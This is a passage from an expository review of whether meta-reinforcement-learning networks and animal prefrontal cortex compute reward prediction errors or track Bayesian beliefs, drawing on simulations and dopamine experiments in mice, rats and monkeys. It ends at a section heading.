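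The simulations don't establish whether the hidden units also compute a reward prediction error. These units receive each reward and carry information about the expected reward, so they could compute the error by subtraction. But the error compared with dopamine recordings is calculated from the network's value output, so it would match them equally well whether or not the hidden units performed that subtraction.

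### Dopamine-like errors from two hidden units

Even a very small network can yield reward prediction errors. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues used TD learning to train recurrent networks that only estimated value and made no choices. Each network received an odor, a reward or nothing every 200 milliseconds of simulated time.

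They based the tasks on experiments with mice. In one version, a reward always followed an odor after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In the other, the reward failed to come on 10 per cent of trials. This small change reverses what a long wait means. If the reward is certain, it becomes more imminent the longer the mouse waits, so a late reward is less surprising than an early one. If the reward may not come, a long wait is a bad sign. By the time half of all rewards would have arrived, the probability that this trial has none has risen from 10 to 18 per cent:

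0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

By the time nine-tenths of the rewards would have arrived, the probability that no reward is coming is 53 per cent, so a reward that does come is a considerable surprise. The mice's dopamine responses fit this pattern, shrinking with longer waits when reward was certain and growing with longer waits when it was not.

Hennig and colleagues calculated δ from the trained networks' value estimates and found the same two patterns. The errors were also nearly identical to those of a comparison model that was given the task's true probabilities and used them to compute the exact probability of each of 25 possible states at each moment. The networks had learned only from the sequence of odors and rewards.

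In another task, trials came in blocks of five, with rewards that were either all small (1 microliter) or all large (10 microliters), and only the rewards showed which kind of block it was. Here too the calculated errors behaved like dopamine responses in mice, changing over the first trials of a block as evidence about its type accumulated. Similarly, a meta-RL network has to use recent rewards to work out which version of a task it faces.

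Hennig and colleagues' main networks had 50 hidden units, but two units were enough to match the comparison model's errors on the task with missing rewards. The activity of these small networks carried much less information about the 25-state belief than that of larger ones. They also left some networks' recurrent connections at their random starting strengths and trained only the final weights that turn hidden activity into a value. With suitably scaled random connections, these networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones and also reproduced the dopamine patterns.

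Dopamine-like prediction errors (δ) are weak evidence about what happens inside a network, because researchers calculate δ from the network's values afterwards. The network itself need not contain δ. A large trained network, a two-unit network and a partly random one can all produce values that give much the same δ.

### An error the network does receive

Wang and colleagues' last simulation used a different design, based on a rat experiment by Stopper, Tse and colleagues (2014) in *Overriding phasic dopamine signals redirects action selection during risk/reward decision making*. The rats chose between a safe lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that only sometimes gave a large one. When the researchers suppressed dopamine activity as one lever delivered a reward, the rats came to choose that lever less. When they triggered dopamine release after the risky lever gave no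 reward, the rats chose it more.

On the standard account, these false errors changed the rats' synapses. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the same shifts could happen without changing any connections. This was possible only if δ reached the part of the model that selects actions.

The model was split into two recurrent networks of 48 units each, a *critic* and an *actor*. The critic received the observation, the last action and the last reward, and estimated value. The program used these estimates to calculate the reward prediction error, δ. The actor then received the observation, the last action and, instead of the last reward, this δ, and chose the next action.

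The split was necessary because the error for one step, δ, depends on the critic's value estimate for the next step. If δ were an input to the critic at that next step, the critic's estimate would depend on δ, which cannot be calculated without that estimate. The actor can receive δ because the critic can produce its estimate first.

In the simulated task, the safe lever always paid 1. The risky lever paid 4, with a probability of 0.5 in some episodes and 0.125 in others, so its average payoff was either 2 or 0.5. Each episode began with five forced pulls of each lever, followed by 20 free choices. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and ran 1,333 test episodes under four conditions. One was a control with normal errors. In the others, they altered δ on its way to the actor, and the actor's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats':

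| When | Change to δ | Choice of the risky lever |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lever pays | −4 | less often |
| Safe lever pays | −1 | more often |
| Risky lever does not pay | +1 | more often |

Since the weights never changed, the altered errors must have influenced behavior through the actor's activations. The rats' behavior therefore doesn't by itself show that dopamine was changing their synapses. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine may both train connections slowly and carry information about recent rewards into the prefrontal network, where activity can respond to it immediately.

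This is good evidence that the actor uses the number it receives, but it is less clear that the actor uses it as an error, because each manipulation is equivalent to changing the reward inside the actor's input. Suppose the critic expects 2 from the risky lever, and leave out the value of later trials. A payoff of 4 gives δ = 4 − 2 = +2. Subtracting 4 turns this into −2, the same error as when the lever pays nothing (0 − 2 = −2). Subtracting 1 when the safe lever pays likewise cancels its reward of 1. Adding 1 after the risky lever fails gives −1, as if the lever had paid 1.

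An actor that used δ only to infer how much reward had arrived could shift its choices in the same way. Wang and colleagues' account allows for this, since they note that the network needs information about recent rewards and that "any signal that is robustly correlated with reward would suffice" for this purpose.

The design also made the actor's reliance on δ more or less inevitable. Wang and colleagues programmed the subtraction, fed its result to the actor and removed the actor's direct reward input. Without δ, the actor would have had no direct information about the levers' rewards, so it had to use δ to learn the task. Training determined how the actor responded to δ. In the reversal and two-step simulations, by contrast, training produced well-informed values, but the error that the researchers calculated from them was not fed back into the network.

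## Whether the hidden state tracks beliefs or errors

Researchers calculated the dopamine-like errors outside the network, but its hidden units might also encode a prediction error. Several groups have examined what these units encode, and two accounts explain most of their findings. In the first, the network keeps an estimate of reward and uses a prediction error to correct it. In the second, the network infers which version of a familiar task it is performing, which doesn't require a prediction error.

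### What the units carry

Wang and colleagues examined single hidden units in a simulation based on recordings from monkeys that chose repeatedly between two targets. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex carried information about the last choice, the last reward, the current value of the targets and the coming choice. In the simulated task, an option became more likely to yield a reward the longer it went unchosen. An option with a baseline probability of 0.3 yielded one with probability 0.3 if the network had chosen it on the previous trial, and 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, if the network had passed it over for two trials.

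The researchers froze the trained network's weights, ran it for 500 episodes and compared the activity of its 48 units at the start of each trial with four quantities. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the influence of others. The units encoded the last action, the last reward, the interaction between the two, and the value of choosing left. They generally encoded the upcoming action more strongly than any of these.

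Prediction error was not one of the four quantities. The units carried both the last reward and a value, from which an error could be computed, but either kind of learner would need those. The interaction between action and reward doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. A unit that carries it responds differently to a win on the left and a win on the right. A learner that corrects values by an error needs this information to update the value of the option it chose, and a learner that infers which option is better needs it because a win on the left and a loss on the right can support the same conclusion.

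In the simulation with stable and volatile periods, 37 per cent of the units tracked volatility. For each episode, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted a unit's activity from whether payoffs were stable or volatile, the previous reward, the next action and the true payoff probability. They counted the units for which volatility had a statistically significant effect. Volatile trials always filled one half of an episode, so a unit whose activity drifted over time could have met this criterion. A further analysis avoided the problem by comparing different episodes at the same trial.

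Since the network had to infer volatility from outcomes, this result fits the idea that it infers hidden facts about its task. But a learner that uses prediction errors could keep a running average of the size of its recent errors, and that average would also rise in volatile periods.

The reversal task, in which two cues swap values without a signal, gives clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues plotted the network's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. At the start of each trial, before any cue appeared, the activity fell into clusters according to which cue was currently rewarded. After a single outcome revealed a swap, it jumped to the other cluster. A network that tracks a latent state, a fact about the task that it can't observe directly, should do this. But rewards in this task were certain, so a learner that linked the two cues' values and corrected them at a learning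 rate near 1 would jump just as far.

In some tasks, it is hard to tell whether a unit carries an estimate of reward or just a copy of the latest reward. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained LSTM networks on four-armed bandits with drifting payoffs. They found the direction in the hidden activity that best predicted the network's value output. Position along this direction had a correlation of 0.97 with the reward from the previous trial. The payoffs drifted slowly and the networks usually stayed with the same arm, so the last payoff was already a good estimate of the next one.

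### Inferring which task it is

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat meta-RL as a problem of partial observation. In their formulation, the state of the environment includes the identity of the current task, but the agent only sees observations and rewards. To act well, it needs a *belief*, a probability for each task it might be facing. If the task stays fixed, Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step:

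new belief in a task = η × old belief × probability of the latest observation and reward in that task

The factor η scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Alver and Precup hypothesize that the LSTM's hidden state acts as this belief and that the policy layer uses it to choose actions.

One experiment tested whether an RL² agent's memory serves only to identify the task. It compared a standard RL² agent with another, called RL¹, whose hidden state was wiped between attempts but whose observations included the task's identity from the second attempt on. If memory served only to identify the task, the two agents should behave alike.

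In one test, one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other never gave any. Both agents picked an arm at random on the first pull and then chose correctly on the remaining nine, for an average total reward of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. In the other test, a goal lay at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the activity acts as a belief about the task. The experiments show that the RL² agent behaved as if it had learned the task's identity, but not how it stored or updated that information. A learner could instead start by valuing both arms at 0.5, correct the chosen arm's value by a prediction error, and always pick the arm with the higher value. It would stay with the first arm if the first pull is rewarded and switch if not, so it would also average 9.5 at any learning rate above zero.

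The belief account explains some results that otherwise look odd. Other researchers had given an RL² agent the output of a separate network trained to identify the task, and the agent's final behaviour stayed much the same. Alver and Precup expected this, because the agent would already be inferring the task itself. The account also explains why an RL² agent trained to make a simulated ant robot run forwards could not make it run backwards, because running backwards was not among the tasks it had learned to tell apart. The networks' model-based behaviour is less surprising on this account too. An accurate belief about the task depends on how actions lead to observations and rewards, so training for accurate beliefs would build in that knowledge.

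### Two descriptions of one update

The two accounts are hard to separate because a change in belief often produces exactly the change in expected reward that a prediction error would. Take the learner described earlier, which starts with every payoff probability equally likely and only counts wins and losses. After w wins in n pulls, its expected reward is m = (w + 1)/(n + 2). If the next outcome is r, the count of wins rises by r and the count of pulls by 1:

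m(new) = (w + r + 1)/(n + 3)

Since w + 1 equals m(n + 2), the change is

m(new) − m = (m(n + 2) + r)/(n + 3) − m = (r − m)/(n + 3)

Each outcome changes the estimate by the prediction error multiplied by a learning rate of 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of earlier outcomes. Two rewards in a row raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667 and then to 0.75, at learning rates of 1/3 and 1/4.

The same thing happens when the learner has just two possibilities to consider. Suppose an arm pays with probability 0.9 in its good state and 0.1 in its bad state, and the learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that the state is good. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A reward raises the belief to

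0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the expected reward to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The error was +0.5 and the estimate moved by 0.32, so the implied learning rate is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64. A second reward raises the expected reward to 0.89. This time the error was only +0.18 and the implied rate is 0.39.

Both examples follow from the rule that the expected change in a Bayesian learner's estimate is zero, because the estimate already includes any change the learner could predict. The changes after a win and a loss, weighted by the probabilities of winning and losing, must therefore cancel out. When the outcome is 1 or 0 and the arm's payoff probability stays fixed, the changes cancel only if they are proportional to r − m. The learning rate is the variance of the learner's belief about the payoff probability, divided by the variance of the next outcome, m(1 − m). For a completely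 unknown arm, this is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3, as before.

Some Bayesian methods contain the error explicitly. Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models to the choices of their best-performing type of network. The best fit came from a Kalman filter, a Bayesian method for tracking a drifting quantity, combined with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. After each payoff, the filter changes its estimate by κ × (r − estimate), where

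κ = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise)

Both terms are variances. The noise variance in this task was 16, so κ would be 0.5 if the uncertainty about an arm were also 16, and 0.2 if it were 4. The good fit suggests the networks behaved like learners with a changing learning rate, but it doesn't favour beliefs over errors, because a Kalman filter uses both.

Yet a learner can make a perfect Bayesian update without forming an error anywhere. In the task with two states, it can store the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its belief that the state is good. Each reward then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, and each missing reward subtracts 2.20, whatever the learner expected. The table follows it through two rewards and then a missing reward:

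| Outcome | Log odds | Belief | Expected reward | Error an observer calculates | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| Reward | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | +0.50 | 0.64 |
| Reward | 4.39 | 0.99 | 0.89 | +0.18 | 0.39 |
| No reward | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.89 | 0.08 |

An LSTM cell could hold this running total with its forget gate fixed at 1. If the good state could switch between trials, the cell would also have to shrink the log odds towards zero, which again requires no prediction error. The network's value output would reflect the evidence so far, and prediction errors that a researcher calculated from it would shrink as rewards became expected, even though the network itself never subtracted the expected reward from the reward received.

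### How close trained networks come to exact beliefs

Trained networks might compute something close to exact beliefs, or might only behave as if they did. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared LSTM networks with exact Bayesian learners on 14 simple tasks. Ten required predicting the next observation, such as the next result of a biased coin, and the researchers trained those networks on prediction accuracy instead of reward. The other four were two-armed bandits. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian learners.

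Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of a network and a Bayesian learner using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine *simulates* another if each state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, with outputs and transitions between states preserved. If each can simulate the other, the two do the same computation. The researchers gave the network and the Bayesian learner the same inputs, then trained small networks to translate each one's states into the other's.

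Translation worked well from the trained network to the Bayesian learner, but less well in the opposite direction. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' states retain more information than the task requires. For a biased coin, the Bayesian learner only counts heads and tails, so heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads leave it in the same state. Training doesn't require an LSTM to discard the order of the flips, so the two sequences may leave it in different states, and a single Bayesian state can't translate into both.

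On the bandit tasks, the researchers could often translate an untrained network's states into Bayesian ones about as accurately as a trained network's. A large random network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for each history of inputs, and a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from those patterns. Finding a belief or a prediction error in the hidden state therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to keep the belief or use the error.

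In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to harder problems. In one, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It gains 10 for finding the treasure, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and can give up 1 to listen for an unreliable clue. In some versions the tiger moves. Standard RL² agents came close to the best possible reward on most of the tasks, but their recurrent states failed to match exact beliefs, in the same direction as in Mikulik and colleagues' study.

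Standard agents failed on the hardest version of the moving tiger and on a variant of the eleven-armed bandit. In the bandit task, Kuo and colleagues' RL² agents learned to pull the informative arm but did not use the information consistently. Wang and colleagues' network had solved an eleven-armed bandit in 2016, but Kuo and colleagues describe their variant as harder because its feedback was less structured.

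Kuo and colleagues also trained agents whose recurrent network learned only to predict the next observation and reward. It passed a compressed summary to a separate policy network, which learned from reward. These agents solved both problems that the standard agents had failed to solve, and their summaries were closer to exact beliefs. They also performed better when the task changed. After training with a moving tiger and clues that were 70 per cent reliable, they scored about −16 when the clues became 80 per cent reliable, compared with about −26 for RL².

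The new design draws on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly compares its predictions with its inputs. But Kuo and colleagues used prediction errors only to train the weights. During testing, the policy received the summary, and the agent did not need to calculate how wrong its last prediction had been. The results from the agents that came closest to exact beliefs are therefore no extra reason to expect a prediction error in the running network.

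### What behaviour can reveal

A learner with a fixed learning rate changes its estimate most after the most surprising outcomes, but a Bayesian learner that has become confident may barely change its estimate after them. In the table above, a missing reward after two rewards lowers the Bayesian learner's expected reward from 0.89 to 0.82. With a fixed learning rate of 0.39, it would fall to 0.54.

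The order of outcomes can also distinguish belief tracking from error tracking. If an arm's payoff probability never changes, a Bayesian learner that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely will estimate it at 0.6 after either win–loss–win or loss–win–win. A learner that starts at 0.5 and corrects its estimate by half of each prediction error gives more weight to recent outcomes, so it ends at 0.69 after win–loss–win and 0.81 after loss–win–win.

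In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used differences like these to identify a learner's strategy. For each trial, they plotted the learner's current preference between two actions, measured as the log odds of choosing one over the other, against how far the latest outcome shifted it. A reward for the less preferred action shifts the preference a lot in the reinforcement learning models but only a little in the Bayesian models. The Bayesian models also treat a missing reward for one action as equivalent to a reward for the other, whereas in the model-free models a missing reward tends to push the preference towards indifference.

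They trained a meta-RL agent on the two-step task and made the same kind of plot. The agent's plot resembled that of a Bayesian learner that tracks a single belief, not that of model-based reinforcement learning, but the match was not exact. In the Bayesian model, a given preference and outcome always produce the same shift, while in the trained agent the shift also varied somewhat with earlier inputs. This is consistent with Mikulik and colleagues' finding that trained networks retain more of their history than they need. Before training had converged, the agent's strategy matched none of the known models.

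The latter result fits earlier work by Ji-An and Mattar, whose networks moved closer to a latent-state solution with more training. The hidden activity in these networks fell into groups according to which second-stage state the network had reached and whether it had received a reward. Within each group, the points lay along a curve, and their position along it roughly matched the network's action probabilities. The hidden state thus held both the latest outcome and something like a running belief. Ji-An and Mattar call this an "augmented" latent-state representation.

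Networks fitted to real animals gave different results. Ji-An and colleagues trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice, and the networks did so better than any of more than 30 standard models. A single-unit network's whole strategy can be shown in one plot. In a network fitted to one monkey on a reversal task, preferences shifted sharply after surprising rewards and drifted towards indifference when no reward came. These are signs of model-free reinforcement learning, so a well-trained artificial agent may be a poor guide to the strategy an animal uses.

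Behaviour can rule out particular learning rules, such as one with a fixed learning rate, but it can't rule out that the network uses prediction errors. A learner that updated its estimate using a prediction error, and adjusted its learning rate correctly, would make the same choices as a Bayesian learner. It can also match the Bayesian treatment of missing rewards, in which a loss on one action counts as a win on the other, if it keeps the values of the two actions opposite and counts a missing reward as −1.

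### What activity could reveal

Hidden activity allows a sharper test of whether a unit tracks beliefs or errors, because two outcomes can produce the same error but different changes in belief. Suppose a network plays a bandit in which exactly one of two arms is good, and its belief is evenly split between them. A win on either arm produces an error of +0.5. A unit that encodes the error should respond equally to both wins, while a unit that encodes the belief that the left arm is good should become more active after a left win and less active after a right win.

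A harder case for this test is a unit that carries only the size of the change in belief. It would respond equally to both wins, and its response would shrink as rewards became expected, much like an error. To distinguish this signal from an error, an experimenter could hold the expected reward constant and vary the network's certainty. Suppose the network trains on arms with every possible payoff probability. An arm it has never pulled and an arm that has paid on 49 of 98 pulls both have an expected reward of 0.5. If either pays on the next pull, the error is +0.5. By the formula above, the estimate should rise by 0.5/3 (about 0.17) for the new arm but only 0.5/101 (about 0.005) for the familiar one. A unit that carries the error should respond equally to the two rewards, while a unit that follows the change in belief should respond much more strongly to the reward from the new arm.

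## Tests of the theory in animal brains

Wang and colleagues propose their network as a model of the prefrontal cortex, so experiments on animals can test it. If they are right, blocking changes to prefrontal synapses should stop an animal from getting better at a task over many days, but an animal that already knows the task should still learn from one trial to the next. They also suggest that dopamine can convey information about a reward directly to prefrontal activity. In that case, an artificial burst of dopamine could shift the next choice before any synapse has changed.

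### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eye sockets. Their mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded the better spout with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175), and the water stayed until the mouse collected it. These probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to follow recent rewards more closely.

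The researchers gave OFC neurons a light-activated protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme neurons need to strengthen their synapses. Under light, the protein prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. Five mice with the inhibitor and five littermates without it received light in the OFC for three seconds after every choice, over 30 sessions. The two groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better spout less often, made less use of past rewards and took longer to settle into a stable strategy. The light did not alter the neurons' firing rates, which suggests it interfered with learning rather than the OFC's general function.

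Another five mice had the inhibitor but learned the task without the blocking light. Once these mice were experts, the researchers switched the light on every other day for 20 days. The light made no detectable difference to the mice's performance or their use of past rewards.

The expert mice still needed activity in the OFC to base their choices on past rewards. In six other mice, Hattori and colleagues silenced the region on about 13 per cent of trials, from shortly after one choice until just before the next. On those trials, past rewards had almost no influence on the mice's choices, which instead followed a fixed preference for one side.

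Wang and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but the light blocked only one kind of plasticity in one region, whereas freezing an artificial network's weights stops all of them from changing. The experts could still have learned from trial to trial through changes to synapses elsewhere, for instance in the striatum, where the standard theory of dopamine places them. Hattori and colleagues also note that the inhibitor spares forms of plasticity that don't depend on CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. With only five experts, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

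The silencing experiment is another reason for caution, because the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after the OFC had been silenced. If the mouse had kept its running estimates only in OFC activity, several seconds of silencing should have erased them. Unless the silencing was incomplete, some record of earlier rewards must have survived in other regions or in synapses. Hattori and colleagues also expect other regions to help maintain values.

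The researchers also trained artificial networks on the task. They updated the networks' weights only after each session of 500 trials, to push the networks towards learning through their activity. They write that with updates after every trial, the networks would learn through their weights instead. The researchers therefore built into the simulation the separation of fast and slow learning that they found in the mice.

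### Values in the OFC, errors elsewhere

Hattori and colleagues recorded from OFC neurons in seven mice and decoded three quantities: the difference between the two spouts' values, their sum, and the value of the spout the mouse had just chosen. The last two became easier to decode over training. The researchers do not report a reward prediction error in the OFC, though such errors appear in the model they fitted to the mice's choices and in the program that trained the artificial networks. They suggest that the OFC serves as the actor, while the critic may lie in other prefrontal areas, the striatum or the midbrain.

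One of their analyses comes close to decoding an error. Neural activity and values both drift slowly during a session, so they can appear related by chance. To avoid this, the researchers used the change in activity between neighboring trials to predict the change in value. Suppose a mouse chooses the same spout twice in a row, values it at 0.4 and receives water on the second choice. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The change of 0.3 is the prediction error, 0.6, multiplied by the learning rate. Predicting that change therefore recovers a scaled error. But the researchers subtracted one trial's activity from the next themselves, much as Wang and colleagues subtracted one value output from another, so the analysis could work even if the neurons carried only the value before and after the update.

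The OFC data contain no reported errors, but other parts of the cortex do seem to carry them. Makino and Suhaimi (2025), in *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, imaged several regions of the upper cortex in mice and found neurons whose activity reflected prediction errors accumulated over varying lengths of time. This coding emerged as the mice learned, and higher-order regions reflected errors accumulated over longer periods.

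### A reward that makes leaving more attractive

*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) reports how prefrontal activity changed as rats learned a new rule about rewards. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two ports that gave liquid food with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For the first week or two, these probabilities did not depend on the rat's visits. Then the researchers made the probabilities in a patch fall while the rat stayed there and recover when it moved to another.

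At first, the rats usually stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. Within a week, they were making short trips to a poorer patch and then returning to the best one, often even when they had just found a reward in the poorer one. A learner that simply raises its estimate of a patch's value after each reward would be more likely to stay.

Throughout this period, the researchers recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats. They excluded a fifth rat, which had trained differently and whose choices fit their behavioral model poorly. From this activity they decoded a "switch value", which rises as leaving the current patch becomes more attractive. On the first day with the new rule, a reward on entering a patch lowered the switch value. By days five to seven, the switch value rose after entry even when the rat had received a reward. In three of the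 four rats, the switch value also began to drop more sharply when the rat re-entered a patch, before the rat could know whether food would come. That drop is consistent with the rat inferring that the patch had recovered.

A simple rule that corrects a patch's value by the latest prediction error can't produce the later pattern, because a better-than-expected reward would make the patch more attractive. The rats still used rewards to tell good patches from bad ones. They might have corrected a long-term estimate for each patch by prediction errors and then adjusted it for depletion, or they might have kept something more like a count of wins and losses. The recordings show that prefrontal responses to reward changed with training, but not which calculation produced them. Sun and colleagues also did not measure or block the synaptic changes that presumably caused this change.

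### Monkeys and an imitating network

In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck compared monkeys with artificial networks to examine a belief more directly. They analyzed an experiment in which two monkeys chose between an option that was rewarded 70 per cent of the time and one that was rewarded 30 per cent of the time. The probabilities swapped once, near the middle of each block of 80 trials. The researchers looked for the pattern of prefrontal activity that best tracked the probability that the swap had already happened.

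Activity along this pattern generally rose after a missing reward and fell after a reward. It held steady at the start of each trial, then changed as the monkey chose and saw the outcome. Kim and colleagues could predict its level on the next trial by adding one of two fixed amounts, depending on whether the monkey got a reward. A learner that accumulates evidence about a latent state would behave like this. But they estimated those amounts as averages over many blocks, so the good fit doesn't rule out that surprise also affected the size of each change. They did not look for prediction error in the neurons.

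Their 40 artificial networks showed activity similar to the monkeys'. Pushing a network's activity along the reversal pattern made the network switch sooner, and pushing against the pattern made it switch later. The researchers made no equivalent intervention in the monkeys. They trained the networks to copy choices derived from a Bayesian model that inferred when the odds had swapped, rather than training them by reward. The networks received a signal for "rewarded" or "not rewarded", but no reward prediction error (RPE) was involved, even in training. If the resemblance to the monkeys is sound, an artificial network can develop prefrontal-like activity without an RPE in either its outer or its inner loop.

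The journal's editors called the study "valuable" but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer found it difficult to judge when the networks could reasonably be compared with the recordings. Another pointed out that the analysis aligned trials to the point at which the subject changed its choice, so a signal that peaks there and then falls may partly result from this alignment. The same reviewer questioned training the networks by imitation and giving them only inhibitory connections. A further criticism was that the statistical method used to find the reversal pattern may not isolate the direction in which the network computes the probability. In their reply, Kim and colleagues agreed that it would be more natural to train the networks to solve the task without the Bayesian model. They had used only inhibitory connections partly to save computer memory.

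### Dopamine as an input to activity

None of these experiments tests whether dopamine informs prefrontal activity directly. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the risky lever, false errors changed a network's choices while its weights stayed fixed. Parker, Baidya and colleagues (2022), in *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc*, built a similar model around recordings from mice. (NAc is the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.)

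The mice chose between a lever that gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that gave a reward 10 per cent of the time, and these probabilities swapped without a signal. Neurons running from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens fired in sequences that depended on which lever the mouse had pressed. The sequences outlasted the delay before the reward, so they could help link a choice to its outcome.

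Parker and colleagues fed these recordings into two models. In the first, dopamine changes the strength of synapses after every trial. The researchers were unsure whether real synapses in this region change that quickly, so they fixed the second model's weights after training. The second model has a recurrent critic that estimates value, a simulated circuit that calculates the RPE, and a recurrent actor that receives the RPE and its own last action.

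After training, the main pattern of activity in the fixed-weight actor depended most strongly on the product of the last choice and the RPE. A positive error after a left press and a negative error after a right press both pushed this activity towards a left choice, and the effect faded over about three trials. This adds somewhat to Wang and colleagues' simulation by describing how the actor accumulates the errors it receives.

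As in that simulation, though, the actor might use the error only to detect whether a reward came. Suppose the critic expects 0.7 from the good lever and 0.1 from the bad one. If we ignore the value of later trials, a reward gives an error of +0.3 on the good lever and +0.9 on the bad one, and a missing reward gives −0.7 and −0.1. The sign alone shows whether a reward came. An actor could respond only to the sign, or it could shift its preference three times as far after +0.9 as after +0.3. The published regression doesn't compare these possibilities. As in Wang and colleagues' model, the designers built in the subtraction that produces the error and gave the actor no separate reward input.

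Parker and colleagues tested a prediction of the model in mice. They stimulated the prefrontal input on some trials to scramble it, and, as predicted, the outcome of those trials had less effect on the next choice. But the model with changing synapses predicted the same result, and Parker and colleagues leave distinguishing between the two models to future experiments.

### Rewards that guide choices without dopamine

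Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, changed the dopamine signal in mice doing a version of the two-step task, again with common transitions on 80 per cent of trials. A mouse poked a left or right port, which made an upper or lower port available, and then poked that port for a chance of water. In some periods the upper port gave water with probability 0.8 and the lower port with probability 0.2, in others these probabilities were reversed, and in others both were 0.5.

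Models that inferred a latent state and models that learned a separate value for each second port fitted the mice's choices about equally well, but the dopamine recordings distinguished between them. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response to reaching the lower port on the next trial was smaller, although the mouse had not visited the lower port in between. The signal therefore reflected an inferred value, as it did in Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' monkeys. In the nucleus accumbens, the value of the second port raised the signal when the port became available and lowered it at the outcome, as the formula for δ requires. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* also reports dopamine responses in mice that fit errors calculated from inferred states.

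The dopamine system thus carried a well-informed RPE. To test whether the mice used this RPE for their next choice, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons with light in seven mice and inhibited them in another seven, with five controls for each group. They did this on a quarter of trials, either just after the first choice or when a sound announced the outcome.

| Dopamine neurons | Light just after the first choice | Light at the outcome |
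|---|---|---|
| Stimulated | Mouse more likely to repeat the choice | No detectable effect on the next choice |
| Inhibited | No detectable effect on the next choice | No detectable effect on the next choice |

Real rewards strongly affected the next choice. After a reward reached by an uncommon transition, for example, the mice tended to switch sides, as a model-based learner would. Stimulation at the outcome had no such effect. The Bayes factor was 0.048, meaning the data were about 21 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it acted like a reward. For inhibition, the ratio was about 16.

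The light was strong enough to affect behavior. The same stimulation made mice poke a port to receive more of it, and inhibition turned mice away from a choice in a simpler task. Stimulation at the outcome also made the mice start their next trial sooner. So dopamine affected their readiness to act but not which side they chose.

This is evidence against the idea that prefrontal activity relies on dopamine for information about reward, at least in well-trained mice on this task. The mice also heard the outcome sound and tasted the water, while the simulated actors received only δ. A brain with several sources of this information might give dopamine little weight, or use it only when the other sources are unclear.

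Other experiments have found that dopamine at the outcome does affect later choices, including the rat experiment that Wang and colleagues simulated. Parker and colleagues also cite earlier work on their own lever task in which inhibiting dopamine neurons acted like a negative error. The results may differ because the choice comes just before the outcome in the lever tasks, while in the two-step task the mouse makes another poke in between. If dopamine strengthens whichever action the animal has just taken in its current situation, a burst at the outcome of the two-step task would strengthen "poke the upper port when it is lit", which wouldn't help the mouse choose between left and right on the next trial.

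Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built an artificial network that works this way. A recurrent "cortex" learns to predict the next observation, and a feedforward "basal ganglia" network learns values and actions from RPEs. With the weights fixed, the recurrent activity tracked which port was better, and the network's choices followed that activity. A reward at one port raised that port's value and lowered the other's, as in the mice. The researchers simulated a dopamine burst as a change to the basal ganglia weights. This change altered the next choice if it came just after the first poke, but not if it came at the outcome.

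An artificial network can therefore adapt to rewards through its activity, and supply the values for a realistic dopamine signal, without using that signal to adapt. The design guaranteed this, because the recurrent part neither received an RPE nor learned from one. In meta-RL, however, training by reward shapes the recurrent activity itself, and the results from mice do not show whether the hidden units come to compute an error.

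## How to tell an error the network uses from one an observer can decode

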